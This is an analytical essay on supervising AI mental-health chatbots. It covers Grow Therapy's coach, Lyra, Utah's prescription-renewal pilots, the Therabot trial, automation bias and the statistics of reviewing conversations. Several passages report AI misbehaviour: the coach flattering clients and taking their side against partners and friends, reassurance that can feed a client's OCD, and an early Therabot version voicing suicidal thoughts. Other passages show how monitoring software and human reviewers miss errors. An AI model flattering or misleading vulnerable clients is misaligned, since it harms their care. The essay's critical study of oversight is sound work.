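Pausing the conversation has much the same drawback as waiting for approval, because it cuts the client off while she is in distress. Scult and colleagues admit that she could switch to a general-purpose chatbot. They say that in their experience clients appreciate the advantages of a supervised tool, but they offer no data, and a client who has just been cut off has more reason than most to switch.

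In its April 2026 launch statement, Grow Therapy (2026) claimed that its safety system had correctly identified 99% of potential safety concerns "in relevant conversations" that its staff reviewed. The company doesn't say how many conversations staff reviewed or how it chose them. If the reviewers mostly read conversations that the software had already flagged, they would rarely see a concern it had missed, and the figure would be high whatever the true miss rate.

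Stanford researchers plan to test part of this design. Grow Therapy (2026) announced in June that the researchers would measure how often leading AI models respond harmfully to difficult cases, and whether a dedicated safety reviewer reduces the harm. The benefit of a second model is not yet known. The cases will come from conversations that the coach's screening sent for human review, so the study can't show what the screening misses.

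### What the therapist can see and change

Before a session, the Grow Therapy dashboard shows the treating therapist the main themes of her client's conversations with the coach, mood tracking, and any flagged concerns. She can also open the conversations during a video appointment, unless the client used private mode.

The therapist can switch the coach off for one client or all of them, and she decides whether to restore it after a safety pause. Grow Therapy advises therapists that the coach may be unsuitable for clients with active psychosis, a severe crisis or a poor grasp of reality, and for those with severe personality disorders and unstable attachments. It leaves the decision to the therapist when a client has complex trauma or prefers therapy without AI.

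These controls let a therapist decide which clients use the coach, but give her much less say over how it replies. The white paper says therapists can adjust how particular clients use the company's AI tools, but the Grow Therapy help page describes only an on-off switch. If the client with OCD keeps asking the coach about her stove, her therapist could turn it off, but apparently couldn't leave it on and tell it never to reassure the client about the stove.

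More than half of Grow Therapy's therapists have at least one client who uses the coach. The company doesn't report how many of them read the conversations, and access to the conversations protects a client only if the therapist reads them.

### Scoring every conversation and reading some

The third layer monitors the whole service for problems. The automated evaluator scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness. Psychologists and clinical social workers then read a selection, beginning with safety events. They sample low-scoring and unusually long conversations more heavily, and add a random sample of conversations the software did not flag.

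Quality scores can reveal harm that a check for immediate danger would miss. In another of the paper's mock conversations, a client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder. The coach agrees that the friend is treating the client badly, says the friend isn't in a place to be good to anyone, and endorses ending the friendship. Nobody mentions suicide or violence. The evaluator still rates the conversation unacceptable on three measures, including sycophancy (the tendency to agree with people and flatter them), though it rates the coach's empathy as good.

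The random sample matters because the evaluator may miss the same problems as the coach. If both models treat reassurance as kindness, the evaluator might give high scores to replies that feed a client's compulsions, and clinicians who read only low-scoring conversations would miss them. Reviewers confirmed quality problems about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones, so the scores still help clinicians choose which conversations to read.

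Scult and colleagues advise mental health professionals to find out how often clinicians review a product's conversations, but their paper does not give that figure for the coach. The company states on its help page that staff may read messages "on rare occasions", but on its resource hub it describes routine reviews by licensed clinicians. Neither source gives the proportion of conversations reviewed, and the strength of the third layer depends heavily on whether it is one in ten or one in a thousand.

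### Two corrections

This kind of review exposed a pattern of false alarms over panic symptoms. A therapist who found that the system had paused one client's chat during a panic attack could restore access without investigating further. The quality staff saw these false alarms across several clients, so the company could change the thresholds for everyone.

The best argument for supervising the system is that a team that finds the cause of a mistake can prevent many later ones at once. When a therapist corrects a draft, she helps one client, but the model may make the same mistake with someone else the next day. In the case Scult and colleagues describe, however, the team learned of the problem only after the system had interrupted clients who were already frightened. They don't report how many clients were affected.

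The second correction concerned sycophancy in conversations about other people. Reviewers noticed that the coach accepted clients' descriptions of partners, relatives and friends, and reinforced the clients' views when it should have helped them consider their own part in a conflict. According to the launch statement, a fifth of all conversations with the coach are about relationships, so the fault could have affected many clients.

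The company traced part of the problem to the coach's memory. A language model composes each reply from the text it receives, which can include earlier messages. If a client has spent three weeks describing her husband as selfish, much of that text presents him that way, and the next reply is likely to do the same. The company reduced how much of the earlier conversation the coach receives. Scult and colleagues report that sycophancy scores improved measurably afterwards, but again do not say by how much.

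Someone approving each message might have missed this fault, because any one sympathetic reply can look harmless and the pattern appears only over many of them. But a treating therapist who had heard about the husband for months might have noticed right away that the coach was taking sides. With a shorter memory, the repaired coach could also lose important information, such as an earlier remark that the client was afraid of the husband.

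### How far the results support the design

Scult and colleagues report that by the end of the conversation, clients' language had become more positive or hopeful in 61.9% of conversations, and clients expressed more motivation or readiness to act in 64.9%. Software scored both changes, and neither figure draws on clients' own reports of whether they felt better. Clients may also write more warmly at the end of a conversation out of politeness.

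The company compares new versions of the coach with old ones, but the paper reports no comparison with clients who had no coach and no measurements of symptoms over time. The comparison matters because people tend to seek help when they feel at their worst, and many would have felt better half an hour later if they had instead written in a diary or gone for a walk. Ramotar and colleagues write in their white paper that early data suggest the model is working, but then accurately call the results "early signals, not clinical proof".

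Three of the five people who wrote Scult and colleagues' paper are Grow Therapy employees, one advises the company, and one is working with it on research. These ties don't make their account false, and it is unusually detailed and openly describes two of the product's failures. But they chose which failures to include, and the evidence that the repairs worked comes from the company.

The paper can show that a company is able to run such a system for hundreds of thousands of conversations and learn from some of its mistakes. It provides no direct evidence that clients are safer than if a therapist approved each reply, because the company didn't test the two approaches against each other.

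### A clinical team on call

A therapist may not see an alert from Grow Therapy until morning, but Lyra Health, an American company that provides mental health care largely through employers, has staff available around the clock. Lyra Health's *Introducing Lyra AI* (2025) describes a pilot of its AI guide for people in its coaching programme who have mild to moderate difficulties such as burnout, stress and poor sleep. In May 2026, Lyra Health (2026) announced that it would make the guide generally available in the United States and expand it to other countries during the year.

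Lyra Health's *Building the Blueprint for AI-Enhanced Care* (2026) makes the familiar case for immediate help with the example of a shift worker who needs support at 3 a.m. The company's AI guide answers such a client without waiting for anyone's approval. Lyra started with coaching because coaches teach skills for common problems and the programme already screened clients for risk.

Lyra Health handles danger differently from Grow Therapy. According to its *What AI With “Human-in-the-Loop” Means at Lyra* (2026), the software looks for stated or implied signs of risk and immediately sends those conversations to a care team, which tries to calm the crisis and arranges follow-up care. Providers also use summaries to help them review clients' conversations with the AI, and adjust their support based on what they learn. Although the title says "human-in-the-loop", the design is human-on-the-loop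 for ordinary replies.

A staffed team partly answers the objection that on-the-loop supervision leaves clients alone at night. The team doesn't help if the software fails to recognise the danger, and Lyra Health's descriptions include no figures for missed cases, false alarms or human response times. The service is also an imperfect model for psychotherapy because the usual human helper in its programme is a coach rather than a licensed clinician.

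Some evidence from another company supports quick human contact. In *Crisis Outreach, Treatment Engagement, and Outcomes after Suicide Risk Screenings*, Graupensperger, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2025) studied 6,131 Spring Health users whose screening answers indicated suicidal thoughts and who had not been in treatment in the previous six months. They linked outreach within 24 hours to a faster start in care and better retention, and contact with the outreach staff to a 30% reduction in the recurrence of suicidal thoughts.

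All six authors list Spring Health as an affiliation. People who respond to outreach may also have been more likely to improve anyway. The warnings came from screening, so the study can't show how well software detects danger in a conversation. Still, it gives some reason to prefer an alert that leads to a call from a person over one that waits in a therapist's portal until morning.

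## The case for matching supervision to the task and the evidence

Some clinicians and scholars think the design should vary with the task rather than be the same for everything. They would let software book an appointment on its own but have a clinician judge whether a client is suicidal. For the work in between, they would loosen or tighten supervision as evidence comes in.

Four contributors to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences publication hold versions of this view. Kleinman goes further than any of them, writing in the same publication that a human must always be in the loop.

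Daniel Barron, a psychiatrist, thinks the need for supervision "depends entirely on the task at hand". He contrasts judgement developed over years, such as a clinician's sense of a patient's state from their tone of voice, with decisions based on outside measurements, as when a cardiologist adjusts a drug in response to a blood pressure reading. As clinical trials gradually turn judgement into measurement, Barron expects medicine to become more suitable for automation. He proposes defining the task, describing what the AI would do, and comparing that with how people do it. He would let AI book follow-up visits or give standard advice on sleep, but wants substantial oversight of a definitive diagnosis.

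Jacobson suggests that certification standards could set the required level of supervision based on the evidence that a system is safe and effective. He suggests regulators could enforce that level through mandatory reporting and periodic audits. He thinks no generative AI can yet safely treat a diagnosed condition on its own.

The risk of a task and the evidence for a tool can justify different levels of supervision. A chatbot that gives sleep advice may be low-risk but untested, while a suicide-screening program might be supported by several good trials even though one mistake could be fatal. Clinics should therefore require more evidence before they relax supervision of riskier tasks.

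Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, argues that those who promote AI must show that it does at least as well without a human in the loop. If they can, he would not require one. He thinks some systems might work better without people interfering. People would still decide whether and how to use AI, which is close to what the European guidelines call human in command. Greely also recognizes that "at least as well" will be hard to define if safety gets worse while effectiveness or access improves.

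Robert Levenson, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, expects AI systems to miss some suicidal clients, but he asks how often human therapists miss them too. He warns that people tend to give dramatic failures too much weight and ignore how common they already are. He also points out that supervisors rarely check a therapist's work once her training ends. He asks whether any client would want a therapist without an AI in the loop if software could reliably review session recordings for signs of danger.

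Levenson's principle is fair but hard to apply, because few people outside a therapy session learn what the therapist said in it. The right comparison also varies with the task. A client who writes to an AI coach at 11 p.m. might otherwise use a general chatbot or get no answer, but her therapist would usually write her treatment plan if an AI didn't. The same error rate could therefore be acceptable for the coach but not for the planner.

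### Stages and categories

An early scheme for sorting these uses comes from Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare*. They describe three stages, by analogy with self-driving cars, and illustrate them with CBT for insomnia:

- **Assistive AI** takes over small, concrete jobs. It might collect a client's sleep diary before the session, much as a car warns a driver who drifts out of her lane.
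- **Collaborative AI** produces much of the content, and a human selects or adapts it. It might propose a sleep schedule for the therapist to review before she discusses it with the client.
- **Fully autonomous AI** delivers the whole course of treatment without direct oversight by a clinician.

They call the collaborative stage "human in the loop", but it includes both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop designs. In one example, the therapist edits each message before sending it. In another, a chatbot talks to the client while a clinician monitors the conversation and takes over if necessary.

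Schuster, Plessen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Are Coming*, object to the analogy with cars because a client has to do much of the work of therapy herself, while a passenger can sleep through the journey. They propose five levels of technical capability, from answering exam questions to conducting almost any treatment, and treat clinical effectiveness as a separate dimension. A program might deliver every exercise correctly to a client who never practises any of them. To decide how to supervise a system, a clinic therefore needs evidence of clients' progress as well as of the system's skill.

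The other main scheme, which is more recent, sorts systems by what the software does. It comes from *A Framework for Automation in Psychotherapy* (Imel, Creed and colleagues, 2026), and the University of Utah's *How far can automation and AI support psychotherapy?* summarises its four categories. In category A, software delivers material that people wrote in advance. In category B, AI evaluates a therapist's sessions. In category C, it suggests questions or phrasing to a therapist, who delivers the care. In category D, it writes its own replies to the client, with or without supervision.

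According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Therabot Is In*, the choice among categories can depend on clinical risk, the evidence, the complexity of the judgement and whether a human is available as backup. Vivek Srikumar, one of the paper's six authors, asks why anyone would deploy the riskiest tool when lighter ones, such as note-taking software, already make clinicians' lives easier. Lead author Zac Imel has a commercial interest in category B because he co-founded Lyssn, which develops AI to improve the quality of behavioural health services.

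### Five tasks

Neither group classifies all five tasks below, so some entries are inferences from their descriptions. The last column applies the rule that riskier tasks need more evidence before supervision can loosen.

| Task | Stage | Category | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Part of a fully autonomous system, though it could stand alone as assistive | A, if the software follows a script | Human on the loop |
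| Session notes | Assistive | B, which includes session summaries | Human in the loop |
| Homework practice | Assistive for simple worksheets, collaborative for exposure | A if scripted, D if a language model writes the replies | Human on the loop for exercises the therapist has assigned |
| Treatment planning | Collaborative | C | Human in the loop |
| Suicide risk assessment | Collaborative at most | C if AI prompts the clinician, D if it questions the client | Software can raise an alarm alone, but only a clinician can decide that a client is safe |

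Scheduling is easy to hand over to an AI because the client can see a wrong appointment and change it. But a client with panic disorder who cancels three exposure sessions in a row is probably avoiding them, and her therapist should hear about it. Notes and treatment plans can wait until the therapist approves them.

Homework is harder to place. In an example from Stade and colleagues, a client filling in a worksheet on the thought "I'm unlovable" gives as evidence that she has always felt this way. The AI reminds her that evidence means facts and asks what would stand up in court. On-the-loop supervision seems reasonable here because her therapist chose the exercise, the AI's job is narrow, and a clumsy reply will probably do little harm. But Stade and colleagues put the planning of exposure exercises in the collaborative stage, and a therapist might well want to approve each one.

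When software screens for suicide risk, a false alarm can interrupt a frightened client's support, but a missed danger can lead to a death. This difference is a reason to let software raise an alarm without human approval, but not dismiss one. Stade and colleagues similarly want to grade errors by seriousness, treating a missed mention of suicidality as unacceptable and a mistake in the name of a client's partner as tolerable.

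Clients don't keep to one task, which is the weakness of any such table. Someone halfway through a worksheet may write that she hopes she won't wake up tomorrow, and from that moment the AI is handling suicide risk. Before a clinic relaxes supervision of homework, it therefore needs evidence that the system detects when a conversation has moved beyond the worksheet, as well as good results on the worksheets themselves.

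### Moving from approval to supervision

The graded approach implies that a system can be supervised less closely once it has performed well. Rodman asked for this progression in medicine, with approval first and supervision later. Utah has written one into an agreement on psychiatric prescriptions. Renewing a prescription is much simpler than therapy, but the agreement is a practical example of the approach.

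The company is Legion Health, an online psychiatric clinic. Its AI may renew certain drugs, such as common antidepressants, for stable patients, but may not start a drug or change a dose. The Utah Department of Commerce describes three phases of review. Physicians review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and their rate of agreement with the AI must be above 98%. They review the next 1,000 after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy, with a threshold of 99%. After that, they check a random sample every month. Constantin (2026), in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*, reported on 2 December that the company planned to start by the end of the year, so there are no results yet.

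TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports on an earlier Utah pilot with another company, Doctronic. Over five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. For the rest, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. That rate would fall short of Legion's first threshold, although a physician who asks for more information hasn't necessarily found a dangerous mistake.

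Agreement between the physician and the AI is also a limited test, because Doctronic's reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Fox News' *AI chatbots refilling psych meds sparks debate* reports a concern from the psychiatrist Brent Kious, a co-author of the four categories, that patients may overlook side effects or distort their answers to get the drug. If a patient does, the physician and the AI may agree on the wrong decision.

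When a therapist approves every message, her edits are a good record of the AI's mistakes. But each correction also changes what the client writes next, so the record can't show how the conversation would have gone without her. This matters for problems like the sycophancy that Grow Therapy's reviewers found, which built up over many messages. To see how unedited conversations develop, a clinic would need a second phase like Utah's, in which the AI talks to clients unaided and clinicians read every conversation soon afterwards.

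### How many clean conversations are enough?

Suppose clinicians read a number of conversations and find no serious error. A simple calculation called the rule of three gives the highest error rate that is still plausible. If the true rate is p, and errors occur independently, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. To find the rate at which a clean run would be a one-in-twenty fluke, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

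n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. If the true rate were higher, a run of length n with no errors would happen less than 5% of the time.

If reviewers find no errors in 60 conversations, they can conclude that the error rate is below 1 in 20, which might be good enough for a problem like clumsy wording. Utah's first 250 cases would show a rate below 1.2% if there were no disagreements, but the threshold allows four, which would raise the upper bound to about 3.6%. To show that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 and find no serious errors, or about 47,000 if they found one.

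It is reasonable to require a rate of no more than 1 serious error in 10,000 conversations, because even at that rate Grow Therapy's coach would have made about 35 serious errors in roughly ten months. The coach has 30,000 conversations in less than a month, so the difficulty is getting clinicians to read them.

The calculation also relies on generous assumptions. It requires a random sample, so conversations that software picked out for review don't qualify. It assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the required number of conversations doubles to 60,000. It also treats conversations as independent, but an AI that reassures one client with OCD about her stove on forty nights is repeating one mistake. Thirty thousand conversations with 1,000 clients may therefore provide much less evidence than 30,000 with different people.

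The total number of conversations overstates the evidence on how well a system recognises suicide risk. If 1 in 100 conversations involves suicidal thoughts, only 300 out of 30,000 test this ability. Even if the system recognised the risk in all 300, it could still miss 1 in 100 suicidal clients in future use.

### When the evidence stops applying

A model update weakens the evidence because the clean conversations came from a system the clinic no longer uses. The new model may be better on average and still fail in ways the old one didn't. If nothing is known about how the two compare, the clinic has to start counting clean conversations from zero again. A company can test both versions on the same cases, which justifies some confidence, but only about the kinds of cases it thought to include.

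This complicates human-on-the-loop supervision, because every correction to the system is also an update. When Grow Therapy shortened the coach's memory, conversations from before the change became a poorer guide to those after it. Stanford health policy scholar Michelle Mello, quoted by TechTarget on the Doctronic pilot, warns that vendors may change a tool significantly after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

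Using the same software with a new group of clients causes a similar problem. A clean record among adults with mild anxiety is weak evidence of safety for teenagers or people with psychosis, who may write differently and be harmed by different replies. There may be little evidence even for a group within the original sample. If clients with OCD account for 5% of 30,000 clean conversations, that is only 1,500 conversations, and the upper bound for them is 1 in 500.

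Automated scoring could reduce the work of retesting a system after an update. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a framework in which language models rate AI therapy conversations for patient progress, alliance, fidelity to the treatment and risk, without human annotation. A company could score thousands of test conversations for each new version. But clinicians would still have to read conversations themselves to check the scoring model.

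A low error rate is also not enough, since a chatbot that only advised clients to ask their therapist might avoid serious mistakes without helping anyone. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible Development and Evaluation of LLMs in Psychotherapy* (2024), a policy brief by Stade and others, judges readiness by safety, privacy, equity, effectiveness and implementation.

Companies have an interest in reducing supervision. Legion Health expects some work to progress from clinician-led to supervised and eventually to fully autonomous care. A clinic that accepts the graded approach should therefore decide in advance what would make it require approval again, such as a major model update or a single missed suicide risk. Utah's summary of the Legion agreement gives agreement rates for moving to lighter review, but none for returning to approval.

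## Do clinicians catch the errors that matter?

Both designs depend on clinicians noticing mistakes, whether in drafts or in conversations that software flags. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people spot rare events, though mostly outside therapy. There is much less research on how many mistakes a flagging system misses.

### Watching for rare events

In the Second World War, British radar operators on long patrols sometimes missed submarines that appeared on their screens. To help the Royal Air Force find out why, the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps, one each second. They were asked to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened twelve times each half hour. They missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half hour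 and more than a quarter in the second, and their performance did not recover after that.

Scult and colleagues cite Mackworth's work to argue against reviewing every output. But Mackworth also found ways to keep people alert, which support the case for reviewing every output. Volunteers did much better when they worked in half-hour turns, or when he told them each time whether they had caught the jump.

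Reading drafts is easier than Mackworth's test because a draft stays on the screen until the therapist deals with it, whereas a double jump was over in a second. She can also approve five drafts between appointments and then stop. But Mackworth's volunteers were shown 24 double jumps an hour, while a therapist with a good system might go for days without seeing a serious mistake. Mistakes in drafts can also be harder to recognize. Anyone looking at the clock could see the pointer jump, but a misplaced reassurance may not look like an error even to someone who reads it with full attention.

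### Trusting the software

Even an attentive reviewer can miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how people in settings such as aviation overlook problems that a system fails to flag and act on its wrong advice. A therapist makes the first mistake if she sees no alert on her dashboard and assumes that her client had a quiet week, and the second if she approves a bad draft. Scult and colleagues claim that human-on-the-loop supervision reduces automation bias, but therapists may just trust the flags too much instead of the drafts.

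Most experiments on automation bias among clinicians come from general medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence in the system, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

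| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, so boredom can't explain this. The radiologists had the image in front of them and could have ignored the suggestion. They had also just seen the system get ten cases right. A therapist whose software has drafted good messages for months will have seen many more successes. The system was a simulation, though, and the radiologists knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

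Clinicians did better in a study of automated heart tracings that *Black Box Warning* cites. They still accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A treating therapist who signs every message may therefore be more careful than a volunteer in an experiment.

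A bad draft can also leave a clinician worse off than no draft. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions but wrong advice pushed accuracy below baseline. When the client with OCD asks about her stove, a therapist writing from scratch would probably never think of reassuring her. But if the AI has already drafted a kind, well-written reassurance, the therapist has to notice that it is wrong and reject it.

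The same review reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check independently. A therapist judging whether a sentence will help her client has nothing comparable to the image a radiologist can re-examine. Showing people the software's reasons doesn't reliably prevent this deference, and sometimes makes them trust a wrong recommendation more.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in ordinary medical practice, provides some evidence on the other side. To test whether doctors were simply adopting a chatbot's assessments, researchers compared the notes of doctors who had its help with the notes of doctors who didn't. They could tell the notes apart little better than by chance, and found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the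 chatbot, but it doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong assessment, because the comparison did not count errors caught or missed.

### Checking drafts

Human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from recorded appointments. That is the best result for human checking in this literature. But speech recognition often inserts a word that makes no sense in the sentence, which is easier to notice than a language model's fluent mistakes. The review also found that serious errors survived checking in simulations, and that omissions may be especially hard to spot.

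Doctors do not seem to approve AI-drafted messages blindly. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of them before sending. However, the drafts tended to be longer than doctors' own replies, so some of the editing was probably trimming, which can leave errors in place.

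Researchers at Dartmouth tested six language models on 146,000 messages between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *ai drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*, the models' drafts frequently introduced errors and often left out relevant follow-up questions. A therapist could easily overlook a missing question. Suppose a client writes that she can't sleep since the fight with her partner, and the draft gives sensible advice about sleep. Her therapist might improve the advice without noticing that nobody has asked whether she is safe at home.

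*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that evaluators in Nairobi primary care found fabricated or inaccurate content in 50 of 1,469 AI responses (3.4%). In one type of error, the AI stated that a patient showed no signs of dehydration when the clinical note didn't record whether anyone had checked. A therapy note would have the same fault if it said a client denied suicidal thoughts when nobody had asked her. The evaluators' job was to find errors, so a clinician who signs notes at the end of the day, with an error in about one of every thirty, may well catch fewer.

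No published experiment seems to have measured how many planted errors therapists catch in AI drafts. Psychiatrists, the nearest profession, may start out distrusting AI. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, a study of decision support in depression care, found that psychiatrists preferred support derived from humans. Distrust could make them read AI drafts more carefully, but it could also make them reject good suggestions along with bad ones.

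### Errors in mental health records

The claim that over 40% of AI counselling summaries contain unsupported content comes from *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling* (Yang and Ha, 2026). Yang and Ha examined 139 summaries that a Korean language model had written from counselling transcripts. A program searched each summary for important clinical terms, such as those for risk or addiction, that had no support in the transcript or a reference summary. It flagged 57 summaries, or 41%.

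The figure is a count of keyword flags, which Yang and Ha say are not confirmed clinical errors. No clinician checked which flags were correct. If a client said she lay awake until four every night and the summary called this insomnia, a keyword rule might flag a fair paraphrase. It would also miss a false statement that used none of the words on its list. The model, KoAlpaca, was small and far weaker than current systems, so the figure is weak evidence of what a therapist would get from one today.

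The program also checked for several other problems, including missing sections and overly medical language, and 91.4% of the summaries triggered at least one rule. Yang and Ha propose that any flag should keep a summary out of the record until a clinician has dealt with it. With rules this sensitive, she would have to deal with about nine in ten summaries, and the flags would barely help her decide where to look.

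Other studies in mental health have had mixed results. In *GPT-4 generated psychological reports in psychodynamic perspective*, professors of psychiatry evaluated the model's reports on people with recurring relationship problems and rated the potential harm from fabricated content as unlikely or minor. In *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews*, by contrast, the software produced erroneous and redundant content and did worst on psychopathology, the description of the patient's symptoms and mental state. Telling a delusion from a preoccupation takes training, so an untrained checker would probably miss a mistake in that description.

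Psychiatrists can find such mistakes when they look for them. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, presented as the first qualitative study devoted to AI errors in psychiatric records, psychiatrists sorted the errors in AI-rewritten notes into categories. But a psychiatrist looking for errors reads differently from one who expects the note to be fine and has ten minutes before the next patient.

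### The Therabot trial

The fullest test in mental health of having humans review everything is the trial of Therabot that Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published in 2025. The researchers built the chatbot three times. According to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI*, a reprint of a New York Times story, the first version was trained on online support groups and produced first-person statements of suicidal thoughts. The second was trained on transcripts of therapy training videos and tended to attribute every problem to the user's parents. More than 100 people spent three years writing example conversations to train the third.

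The trial enrolled 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly gave 106 access to Therabot and put 104 on a waiting list. The app sent the first group daily prompts to chat for four weeks. They could then keep using it without prompts for another four weeks.

National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of the trial paper, reports changes on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. After four weeks, the Therabot group's average score fell by 6.13 points and the waiting list's by 2.63. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.93 and 4.22. A fall of five points is enough to matter clinically, so the average Therabot user improved noticeably. But people on the waiting list improved too, and the difference between the groups was about three and a half points.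 The Star's figure of a 51% reduction in depression symptoms doesn't account for the waiting list's improvement.

The other results use Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect. For anxiety, d was 0.84 after four weeks and 0.79 after eight. For concern about weight, it was 0.82 after four weeks and 0.63 after eight. These estimates are imprecise. For example, the true effect on anxiety at four weeks could plausibly be anywhere from 0.38 to about 1.3.

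Users also rated their alliance with Therabot. Their average score on the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI) was 3.59, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, presumably on the short form's five-point scale. The researchers consider this similar to scores in ordinary outpatient therapy, but the trial included no human therapists for direct comparison.

A waiting list is also a weak control. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told the New York Times that the design could not show whether ChatGPT or a game of Tetris would have done as well. Participants knew which group they were in, and they had volunteered to talk to a chatbot. The trial is good evidence that people with clinical symptoms improved more with Therabot than with no new treatment, but that result does not show how well its supervision worked.

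#### When staff read the messages

Accounts of the trial conflict on whether humans reviewed Therabot's messages before or after users received them, the point that matters most for classifying the trial. The Star states that a human reviewed every message beforehand. National Elf Service describes supervision by trained staff "post-transmission". If a reply was inappropriate, staff contacted the participant to correct it.

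The second account is almost certainly right. It matches the trial paper's description of the procedure, and if staff had stopped bad replies before they were sent, they would have had no reason to contact participants about them. Participants also wrote to Therabot in the middle of the night for help with insomnia, which would make little sense if every answer had to wait for a reviewer. Therabot was therefore a human-on-the-loop system, because staff supervised everything it wrote but reviewed it only after it was sent.

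Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that almost 75% of the Therabot group were receiving no medication or other therapy, so most had no therapist who might later notice a problem these staff had missed.

#### How rare the problems were

Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. About 100 people used the chatbot and sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in all, so staff stepped in once for every 900 to 1,000 client messages.

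The safety interventions responded to what clients had written, so they did not necessarily indicate errors by the chatbot. Excluding them, there was one correction per 2,000 client messages. If Therabot sent about one reply per message and a single reviewer spent 30 seconds on each exchange, she would read for nearly 17 hours between corrections. Mackworth's volunteers missed a quarter of the jumps even though they waited only two and a half minutes on average between them.

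The comparison makes it plausible that staff missed some errors, but nobody knows how many. They corrected 13 of Therabot's replies. If they noticed only half of the inappropriate replies, Therabot made 26, and the other 13 went uncorrected. Finding out would require a second team to read the same messages without knowing what the first had found.

Someone did find the 13 replies, and a participant who has received bad medical advice is better off if staff contact her about it, so the trial doesn't show that reviewing everything fails. It also doesn't show how many of the 13 a reviewer would have stopped if she had been approving drafts. She might be more careful if messages went out only with her approval, but she would still be looking for rare mistakes in fluent prose.

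### Reading only what the software flags

Grow Therapy uses software to narrow the search for rare mistakes. Scult and colleagues' main evidence that this works is a fourfold difference between flagged and unflagged conversations.

This shows that a reviewer will find more problems per hour by reading flagged conversations, but not how many problems she will miss. Suppose a company has 1,000 conversations and its software flags 100 of them (all numbers in this example are invented). Reviewers judge 20% of the flagged conversations to be poor, which is four times the rate they would find in the other 900 (5%) if they read them.

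The flagged group contains 20 poor conversations. The unflagged group contains more, 45, because it is nine times as large. A team that reads every flagged conversation and recognises every problem finds 20 of the 65 poor conversations, or 31%.

The same fourfold difference can go with a much better or much worse result, depending on how much the software flags. If it flags a share f of all conversations, and those are r times as likely to be poor as the rest, then the share of poor conversations that it catches is

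rf / (rf + 1 − f)

With r set to 4, this gives:

| Conversations flagged | Poor conversations caught | Poor conversations missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 92% |
| 10% | 31% | 69% |
| 30% | 63% | 37% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 70% | 90% | 10% |

To catch nine in ten, the company would have to flag about 70% of its conversations, which is not far from reading them all.

A clinic therefore needs to know the miss rate, which is the share of poor conversations that the software fails to flag. Scult and colleagues say that flagging captured "a substantial proportion" of quality concerns, but they give neither the miss rate nor the share of conversations flagged. Grow Therapy could estimate the miss rate from its data, because its reviewers read a random sample of unflagged conversations. It would need the number of flagged and unflagged conversations and the share of each group that reviewers found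 poor.

With the same invented numbers, a clinician who read all 1,000 conversations would have to notice only 21 of the 65 poor ones, about a third, to do better than a colleague who caught every poor one among the 100 flagged. She would read ten times as much, and her attention might slip enough that she caught fewer than 21, but the vigilance research doesn't show that she would. Mackworth's volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps in their second hour, though a bad reply is harder to catch.

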